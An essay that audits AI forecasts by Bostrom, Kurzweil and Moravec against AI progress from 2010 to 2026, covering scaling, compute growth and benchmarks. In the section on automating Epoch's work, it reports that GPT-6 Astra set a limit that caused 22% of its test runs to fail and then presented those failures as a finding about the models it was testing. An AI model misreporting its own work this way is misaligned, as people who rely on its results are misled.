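| Superintelligence soon follows human-level AI | Yes | Not yet testable | The condition has not come about |
| Superintelligence by about 2033 | The target | Not yet testable | The date is still ahead |

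The failed step concerns backpropagation, which trains a neural network by working backwards from its errors and adjusting each connection to reduce them. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but that training time rose dramatically with size. He also doubted that real situations could supply the detailed corrections it requires. In the 1997 version he contrasted it with Hebbian learning, which changes a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins and which he called "perfectly scaleable". Language models avoid the shortage of corrections because a program can hide the next word of an existing text and use that word as the answer.

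This mistake made the forecast too pessimistic about software. Bostrom had turned to neuroscience because he thought the usual training method would not work on a large scale. When it did, he no longer had that reason to wait for neuroscience, and human-level AI became easier to reach. If we only counted failures, we would treat this error like any other, even though correcting it moves the expected date earlier.

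The steps that held concern hardware and money, where effort was enough. The three steps that came true in a different way than predicted all concern how a machine would learn. This fits the distinction between grind and insight, but Bostrom's forecast is only one paper, and the steps in other forecasts might not divide so clearly.

### Judging the model as a whole

A model can be right about most steps and still point people in the wrong direction. So after scoring the steps, an auditor should ask whether the cause named in the forecast was the one that actually operated. For Bostrom, the answer is yes for hardware and largely no for neuroscience, though not entirely, because artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons. Evidence of what drove progress after 2010 has to come from outside the forecast.

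The auditor should also ask whether acting on the forecaster's causal model in 2005 would have led someone to the right research. By then the forecaster's advice had had time to matter, but the success of large neural networks was not yet obvious. This checks whether the model was useful, since an author can name a true cause too vaguely for anyone to act on it.

Someone who followed Bostrom's paper in 2005 would have backed faster computers and machines that learn, and avoided hand-coded knowledge, which he thought unlikely to convince sceptics that superintelligence was near. That was good advice. But they would also have looked for the missing learning method in neuroscience laboratories, and might have overlooked people trying to train larger networks by backpropagation.

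In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom reported on the speed of Blue Gene/L, the Blue Brain project, progress in neuroscience and funding for molecular nanotechnology, and found no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In a later piece for the website Edge, he still considered imitating biology the surer route but added that "some unnatural or hybrid approach might well get there sooner". That described what was coming more accurately, but it can't count toward the score of a paper written in the 1990s.

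### Scoring a list of statements instead

The best-known assessments of an AI forecaster used a different method. Armstrong and colleagues divided the description of 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them in random order, from true to false. Each volunteer rated at least ten, and one rated all 172. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" (27% and 15%), and 46% were "false" or "weakly false".

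A second group of volunteers was harsher, rating 30% of the predictions true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reports both groups' results. This group did not work through the predictions in random order. Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct in one count and 127 of 147 in another.

For 2019, 34 assessors made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. According to the technology site Slashdot, they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecidable, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The share of true or weakly true ratings had fallen from 42% to 24%.

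Armstrong and colleagues took the 2009 result as support for Kurzweil's main model, the continuation of exponential trends in computing, and thought 42% impressive for predictions that were often quite specific. They trusted his judgement less because hescored his own predictions so much higher. But a percentage is weak support for a model unless someone shows which predictions depend on that model. Most of the book's predictions describe products and social conditions, and many could come true or fail for reasons unrelated to the speed of computers.

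The results for individual statements are more useful. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* lists each 2019 statement's average rating, from 1 for true to 5 for false, the spread of its ratings, and the share of assessors who could not decide. The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false. These concerned virtual reality and lifelike communication, such as three-dimensional images in ordinary phone calls and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

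The results for hardware were more mixed. Assessors disagreed widely over whether electronic devices had "fully replaced" spinning disks and other moving parts. A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 called the prediction of carbon nanotube chips a total miss, because silicon was still dominant. The same reader gave Kurzweil credit for at least the neural network part of his prediction that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be widely used, and thought most people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. Among the statements about the brain, assessors were most often undecided about the claim that people now "fully recognized" its many specialised regions. Neuroscientists had known about such regions long before 1999, so this was hardly a prediction.

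An audit of AI forecasts should not weight these results equally. Virtual reality failed as a mass product while computers kept improving, so its failure is evidence against Kurzweil's view of what people would do with cheap computing. It is only weak evidence about whether cheap computing would lead to AI. The result for neural networks bears directly on that question, but it counts no more than the result for phone calls in the overall percentage.

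### How the marking can go wrong

Kurzweil's scores of 94% (102 out of 108) and 42% differ partly because the same book was divided in different ways. If three statements depend on a fourth, a mistake in the fourth can count as one failure or four. A forecaster who restates Moore's law for laptops, supercomputers and several kinds of software can get credit for several successes from one correct belief. Listing causal steps reduces this problem because the auditor scores the shared assumption once and notes everything that depends on it.

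Forecasts that combine several claims are also difficult to score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first part false and the second true, then questioned why a claim as easy as the second should count at all. The statement about neural networks and genetic algorithms has the opposite problem. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the part about genetic algorithms would make the whole statement false, even though the part about neural networks was a good prediction.

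If a forecast needs five independent steps and each has a 90% chance, the chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Forecasters who find every step convincing can easily forget that the whole model is less likely to hold than any single step. Multiplying the steps can also give too low an estimate, as Bostrom's neuroscience step shows, because the result may come about in a way the author never considered.

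Loose wording gives assessors room to disagree. The statement with the widest spread in 2019 was that computation was everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". Its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7. The maximum is 2, which occurs when half the assessors choose "true" and half choose "false". Averaging such ratings makes it look as if the assessors had mild opinions when they had strong and opposite ones. Two people should therefore score each step separately and, where their scores differ, first check whether they read the step in the same way.

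Easy predictions raise a score as much as hard ones. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, which called for volunteer assessors, told volunteers to judge only accuracy, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. It also told them to ignore the effects of COVID-19. In 2020 the pandemic briefly made remote lessons and meetings as common as Kurzweil had expected, for a reason unrelated to his model. *Assessing Kurzweil* considers even 30% much better than chance, but readers asked what chance would be, and nobody had a good answer. Comparing his predictions with other people's expectations in 1999 would be fairer. One reader remembered marking agreement or disagreement beside each prediction when the book came out and offered to look for the copy.

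Hindsight makes it hard to judge how difficult a prediction was, and it can also make a prediction look successful when it wasn't. Bostrom's guess for the neuroscience was 2012, the year a neural network trained by backpropagation won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The matching date doesn't confirm his forecast, because he had predicted knowledge of the brain, and the winning network used the method he expected not to scale.

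Hindsight can make a reasonable mistake look foolish. The forecast in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference turned out to be badly wrong, but Armstrong and colleagues argue that it would have looked like the most reliable one available at the time, because its authors were experts, had built working machines, and had divided the problem sensibly. An auditor should therefore record separately whether a step was reasonable given the evidence then available and whether it came true.

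The author's name can also influence the score. People tend to assume that someone impressive in one way is impressive in others, so they read an admired inventor's vague sentence more generously than a stranger's. Armstrong and colleagues recommend assessing predictions without knowing who made them. If that is impossible, they suggest imagining that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and checking that the assessment stays the same. With a causal model, the auditor can go further by giving a second person the steps without the author's name, the title or the final date. That person scores the steps before learning what they were meant to prove.

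## What drove AI progress from 2010 to 2026

Scoring a forecast requires a record of what happened and some idea of why. In 2010 neural networks were one of many approaches to AI. By 2026 nearly every leading AI system was a very large neural network, trained with vastly more computing power than anyone had used in 2010. A few methods made this possible, but they improved while computing budgets grew, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from better methods and how much from more computing power.

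### Larger networks, from photographs to text

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet to name the objects in photographs. It had about 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. They ran it on two graphics chips, which were made for video games and do many simple calculations at once. In that year's ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for about 15% of images, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

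*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) credits the AlexNet paper with helping to start the revolution in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. AlexNet's basic design and its training method, backpropagation, both dated from the 1980s. The main new elements were the chips and the large collection of images.

Text was harder, because the meaning of a word can depend on another word many sentences earlier. The usual network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which compares words in a passage directly and learns which are relevant to each other. During training it can process a whole passage at once, which makes much better use of graphics chips.

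In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models. They found that a model's error falls smoothly as its training compute grows, roughly as

L = L₀ + a·C⁻ᵇ

where L is the error in predicting the next word, C is the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training), and L₀ is the error that no amount of training removes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured b at about 0.093 for small transformers, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of the error above L₀. A laboratory could train a few cheap models, fit the curve, and estimate what a much larger model would gain before paying for it. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind corrected the recipe with a model called Chinchilla. Kaplan's team had recommended spending most extra compute on more parameters, but the DeepMind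 team found that builders should increase parameters and training text equally.

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next word in web pages, books and computer code written by people. OpenAI's GPT-3, trained this way in 2020, could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task.

### Practice on checkable tasks

A model trained only to predict text learns to imitate the people who wrote it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check the answers. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where models practice using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel.

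In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since those releases, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

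Reasoning models also made better agents, which are models that can take actions, such as running code or clicking on a page, and use the results to choose what to do next. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, according to Epoch AI. The evaluator METR measures the length of the tasks AI can handle by how long a person would need to do them. Citing these measurements, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of a well-known forecast based on the brain's computing power, reports that AI could do most tasks that take people seconds, was progressing through those that take hours, and was close to handling those that take a full day.

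### How fast each input grew

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. It puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Over roughly the same period, the cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year. Since 2023, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computation, the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil extended, for about one quarter. The split is approximate because the periods don't match exactly.

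Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If better methods let a company reach last year's results with a third of the compute, and it also uses five times as much compute, its effective compute is fifteen times last year's.

Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates algorithmic progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, including gains from better training data and from training after pretraining. Published estimates for pretraining alone range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found four- or fivefold annual progress in Meta's LLaMA models, with intervals reaching ten. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* proposes a much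 higher rate for matching abilities an earlier model already had, though some readers thought it too high. Astral Codex Ten reported a calculation, based partly on company plans for the next few years, that combines threefold algorithmic progress with 3.6-fold growth in compute, for a total of about 10.7.

The table shows how much the answer affects compute's share of the growth in effective compute, assuming fivefold growth in compute.

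| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute per year | Share due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 70% |
| 3× | 15× | 59% |
| 10× | 50× | 41% |
| 50× | 250× | 29% |

Compute may therefore account for most of the progress or less than a third of it. Anyone who says that hardware or ideas "caused" most of the progress is relying on one of these rows.

Ho himself is suspicious of the tenfold annual estimate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs. Better data could explain part of that gain. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models with different combinations of published designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newest text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest design cut it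 by a factor of 3.7. Their models were tiny by current standards, though, and large models may be less sensitive to poor text. Patel and Han also argue that new designs were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

### Whether better methods need bigger computers

Calculations of effective compute assume that a better method multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most had improved efficiency less than twofold. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes, they could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

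They found a likely explanation when they trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Suppose the removable error of the old method falls as C⁻ᵃ and that of the new one as C⁻ᵇ. The factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed is then

f(C) = k·C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. If a equals b, the advantage is the same at every scale. If the new method's error falls faster, b is larger than a, and the advantage keeps growing with the budget.

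Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to about 10²² operations, a typical large compute budget in 2023. They estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, a further 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6-fold from improvements that work equally well at any scale. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At a small budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the total might be only twentyfold.

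If this is right, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of inventions came from using two inventions on ever larger computers. The measured rate of progress also depends on which design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each word. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because that advantage stays at a factor of two.

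*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the general idea. In its experiments, methods that depend on large amounts of compute did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. A researcher with the computers of 2005 could have invented one of these methods and then had good reason to drop it.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The largest network in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow their gap with transformers, and some earlier studies found that changing a network's design hardly affected how its error falls with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether progress varied with scale and assumed that it did not. Ho also notes that AI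 improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. It seems safe to conclude that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, but not that the 88% figure is accurate.

### Separating causes that grew together

The basic difficulty is easiest to see in an equation. Suppose a model's ability A depends on its training compute C and on the date t, because methods improve with time:

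A = p·log C + q·t

If compute grows at a constant rate g, then log C rises by g each year and A rises by pg + q. We can estimate only this sum from the yearly scores. A rise of 14 points a year could be 14 from compute and none from better methods, or 4 from compute and 10 from methods. Both splits would fit the scores equally well, however many years of the same trend we collected.

Comparisons in which only one input changes much help show what drove progress, and Epoch AI's published scores include several. Meta released four sizes of its LLaMA model in February 2023. The largest used about fourteen times as much compute as the smallest and scored 110 on Epoch AI's index, while the smallest scored 96. The methods were the same, so the difference came from scale, including the extra text used to train the larger models.

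The best comparison for reinforcement learning is between DeepSeek-V3, which scored 133, and DeepSeek-R1, which came out less than four weeks later and scored 140. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model but trained R1 to reason. The gain was about a year's progress at the older rate, although part of it came from R1 doing more computation for each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150, compared with 138 for its GPT-4.5. More training compute cannot explain that difference, because GPT-5 used less of it, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

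Comparisons between companies are less reliable. A company with more compute often has better researchers and data, so a statistical estimate of one input's effect can include the effects of the others. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make one of Ho's earlier estimates of the growth rate up to nine times too high. AI now also speeds up some AI research, adding another cause that grew along with the others.

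Removing an input can show whether it was necessary, but the separate effects of several inputs may not combine to give the total gain. In Patel and Han's experiment, better text and better designs would have given a 44-fold gain if their effects had multiplied. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Either improvement could have produced some of the same gain, so any division of credit between them is partly a choice.

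An input was not enough by itself if people had it and the result did not follow. Backpropagation, for example, existed for decades before AlexNet, and Blue Gene/L reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed in 2005 without leading to general AI. It is harder to show that an input was necessary, because someone might have found a substitute. There is good evidence that large amounts of compute were necessary, since even the best methods give small gains at small scale. The evidence that human text was necessary is weaker, because although every leading general-purpose model learned from it, few people have seriously tried to build one without it.

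### What AI can do in December 2026

GPT-4 scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2023. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, according to *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were in the lead.

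Progress has been fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems with checkable answers. On its hardest tier, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored under 10% in early 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% that summer, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September, according to Latent Space.

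AI has also gone beyond problems with known answers. An OpenAI model solved the Yang–Mills problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the mathematical foundations of the theories that describe nuclear forces. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages and that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

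Results on ordinary work are much weaker. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do. The best met 65% of the requirements on average, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In November Hong repeated the test with newer models, including the two that lead the Remote Labor Index, and none met the standard for employees.

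### Which definitions of human-level AI are met

The forecasters meant different things by success, and the same evidence satisfies some of their definitions and not others.

| Definition | Forecaster | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the world chess champion | Simon | Met in 1997 |
| Learns by reading | Lenat | Met, but without hand-coded knowledge |
| Passes the Turing test | Kurzweil | Met in short conversations, not settled in long ones |
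| Does roughly the range of human intellectual work | The usual meaning of human-level AI | Nearly met |
| Matches people at everything, including physical skills | Moravec | Unmet |
| Far outdoes the best people in almost every field | Bostrom | Unmet |

Whether a program passes the Turing test depends on the rules. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires two-hour interviews, which give judges far more chances to notice something odd.

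People disagree about whether the same models count as AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived when the company released GPT-6 Astra, according to Latent Space. The business professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning its abilities are very uneven. "Jagged" fits the evidence better, because a model that solves open problems in physics can still fail to meet the standard for an ordinary employee. The table therefore says "nearly met", even though AI has passed most experts in parts of mathematics.

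Robotics is further behind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model could practise a task five times and keep its notes and code before trying the task in ten new scenes. The company calls the test a research preview, and success in a simulation would not prove that a robot could do the same work in a real home or factory. Nobody has shown a machine that matches people across the full range of physical work, so Moravec's definition has not yet been met.

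## Forecasts based on growing computer power

About three-quarters of the growth in training compute since 2020 came from higher spending and about a quarter from cheaper computation. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil had based their forecasts mainly on computation getting cheaper. Moravec gave the fullest argument of the three, and Bostrom used a figure from it, so checking Moravec's arithmetic also checks part of Bostrom's forecast.

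### From the retina to the brain

The retina is the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because neuroscientists understood it well and engineers had already written programs that did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to produce one such report, so the retina's work equals

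10⁶ fibres × 10 reports a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 10⁸ MIPS.

Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second is for an efficient program that does the brain's work. It would not be enough to simulate the brain's cells, because it allows each of 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions a second, and a real neuron can send 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time. Moravec expected programmers to imitate groups of about a thousand neurons at once.

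Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's play was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue was about as good as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the check adds little support to his estimate.

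Moravec's estimate also understates the retina's area, giving it as less than one square centimetre when an adult's is about 11. With the corrected area and his thickness of half a millimetre, the brain has only about 2,700 times the retina's volume, so the requirement falls to about 3 million MIPS. This reduction by a factor of 37, or about five doublings of computing power, makes the forecast date five to ten years earlier.

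Moravec forecast a date in the 2020s by plotting how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. That amount had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year in the late 1990s. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), a summary of a book chapter, put the personal computers of 1997 at a little over 100 MIPS. Going from 100 to 10⁸ MIPS takes twenty doublings, which would end in 2017 at one a year, 2027 at one every 18 months, or 2037 at one every two years.

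The forecast depends as much on the $1,000 price as on the brain estimate. Moravec thought that the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power and would pass it within a decade. But he did not expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to do what any person could do, so he thought AI researchers would have to wait until such power was cheap.

### How the estimate changed after 1974

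In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his expectations had developed. In the early 1970s he worked on computer vision and found the laboratory's mainframe far too slow. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In 1974 Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and arrived at 10¹² operations a second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million microprocessors in about ten years, and that researchers could use the resulting machine to evolve the algorithms.

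| Written | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1978 | 10¹² | A $10 million computer | By about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | Before 2030 |

Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain rose a hundredfold, or nearly seven doublings. Over the same years, the price he thought anyone would pay for it fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, or about 21 halvings. Roughly three-quarters of the delay in his predicted date therefore came from his lower expectations about budgets, and the rest from what he learned about brains.

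Moravec's recollection in 2004 differed slightly from what he had written. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the 1988 book, states that the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, and uses 10,000 as a compromise. In 2004 he recalled using the ratio of neurons, which would have given 10¹² instead of 10¹³. He also recalled a price of $10,000 for the personal computer, where the book had $1,000. Even small errors like these are a reason for an auditor to score the early text rather than later recollections of it.

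### Whether Moravec predicted AI by 2010

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote an imaginary conversation in which Moravec says his 1988 book forecasts strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Several readers objected that the book makes no such forecast, and some said its actual forecast was 2028.

The year 2010 appears in the book only as the deadline for the $10 million supercomputer. Yudkowsky assumed that Moravec expected AI as soon as any computer was fast enough. But Moravec did not expect AI researchers to have access to such a computer, and a caption in the 1989 article describes supercomputers costing $10 million or more as "reserved for serious work".

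That article also gives a timetable for the software. Moravec expected general-purpose robots by about 2000 and, perhaps by 2020, a program that would let a robot imagine the results of its actions before taking them. He expected the AI industry to be selling excellent reasoning programs by 2030 that could be added to the robots, though combining the two might take many years. This timetable implies that human-like machines would arrive in 2030 or later.

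The date of 2028 comes from a section of Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) headed "Human equivalence in 40 years". A description of the book repeats the forty years as his forecast for machines, but that section's calculation is about hardware. Kirkus Reviews quoted the book's opening claim that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years", which means by 2038. The date of 2010 is wrong, and 2028 is more exact than anything Moravec wrote. He seems to have expected human-level machines at some time between the late 2020s and 2038.

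Moravec (1978) had predicted 2010 ten years earlier, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, by comparing technology with evolution. The steps from the first neurons to worms, from worms to simple vertebrates, and from simple vertebrates to people each took about 300 million years. Engineers had developed electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by about 1980, so the next step was due in 2010. The forecast depends on milestones chosen at thirty-year intervals and would have been the same whatever computers cost.

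Moravec's later forecasts mostly gave later dates. His 1995 article *Robots Inherit Human Minds* describes four generations of robots, starting in 2000 and each lasting about a decade, with machines surpassing people in about fifty years. In *Robot* (1999), he predicted human-level machines by 2040. Yet in 1998 he mentioned in passing that he was working towards "AI around 2020". An auditor should give little weight to that remark, because he offered no argument for it.

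### The exchange with Hanson

The journal that published Moravec's 1998 paper also published comments on it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked what it meant to say that AI had stalled because researchers had only 1 MIPS of computing power. He argued that if progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. If it depended on the fastest computer any researcher had, he argued, Moravec needed to show how fast that computer was.

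Hanson also questioned the choice of examples. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because those fields required so much computing. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and faster machines might not help with those.

Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a real supercomputer, and that cheaper substitutes had disappointed. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Because the processors communicated slowly, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop computer ran at 20. Giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have put those laboratories about seven years ahead, but he thought the political reaction would have cut funding by 90%.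 Hanson pointed out that even then each remaining researcher would have ten times the computing power, so by Moravec's logic the cut would still speed up progress.

Moravec then worked out a simple model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation that runs at 100 MIPS in the first year. The model assumes that human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS and that the cost of computing halves every year. The budget stays at $200 million a year, but the funder can employ fewer people and buy them bigger machines.

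| Researchers | Computing power for each | AI possible in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | Year 19 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | Year 17 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | Year 14 |

A researcher with k times the computing power reaches the requirement log₂k years sooner. For k = 100 that is 6.6 years, so the machine is ready during year 14. Moravec divided only the money for computers among the ten remaining researchers. If they also got the salaries of the 990 who had left, the machine would be ready about a year earlier.

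He did not think ten people could do it, because progress in AI took a lot of trial and error and much of it depended on luck, so the field needed enough people to try many things. Hanson answered that the model lacked its most important part, a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the power of their machines. If adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

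During the exchange, Moravec remarked that "Microsoft or someone else" might give its researchers far more computing power. He expected this to speed up the work somewhat, but by proportionally less than the increase in power. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Moravec had therefore anticipated the event that would undermine his timetable but left it out of his forecast.

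Another reader, David Villa, argued in the same commentary that $20 million was a reasonable price for proving that human-level AI was possible, and that a little more might buy a machine able to improve itself. Moravec said the real cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people saw a need for it. He added that the computing power one can buy grows only in proportion to the money spent, but grows exponentially the longer one waits.

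That is a good reason for a laboratory with a fixed budget to wait, but it doesn't apply when budgets can grow by a factor of a million. A project that spends $1 billion on a computer instead of $1,000 gains twenty doublings of computing power at once. At Moravec's rate of one doubling a year, this saves twenty years of waiting.

### Training, spending and data

Moravec distinguished between training a program and running it. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the one in a robot, to learn from big collections of examples under human supervision. The manufacturer would then copy the results into every robot. AI companies now work in much the same way, training a model once and running many copies. He also noticed that programs for reading printed text had relied on hand-made rules when computers ran at 10 MIPS and learned from examples at 100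 MIPS, and he expected learning to become more important as computers became more powerful.

But his date depends only on the computing power needed to run the finished program. If a robot's computer does 10¹⁴ operations a second, the factory's computer does 10¹⁷. The factory's computer could have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks, but it would need about 160 years to train Grok 4, which had the largest known training run.

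Leaving out training made AI look closer than it was, and assuming a budget of $1,000 made it look further away. These two large errors nearly cancel, so a forecast that makes both can still arrive at a good date. To finish Grok 4's training in 100 days, a computer would have to do about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 580,000 times Moravec's figure for a brain. At his target price of $1,000 for every 10¹⁴ operations a second, the hardware would cost $580 million, and companies have proved willing to spend sums of that size. The calculation is rough, because real chips run below their rated speed and Grok 4 is not a human-level AI.

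Moravec's forecast also left out data. When Hanson pressed him, Moravec agreed that intuition needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as fast computers. He expected a robot industry to do much of the extra data-gathering, since robots have to deal with the physical world directly. In the 1989 article, he had allowed about ten years for a large community of researchers to assemble the necessary knowledge.

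GPT-3 instead learned from roughly a terabyte of text that people had already written, mostly for other people to read. Hanson was right that knowledge was a limit, and faster computers alone would not have removed it. But a program needs a great deal of computing power to learn from that much text, so Moravec was right that computing power set the pace, and the two limits were more closely connected than either of them had supposed.

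### The price of computing since 1998

Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. By 2004, Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed 10¹³ operations a second, well before his deadline of 2010.

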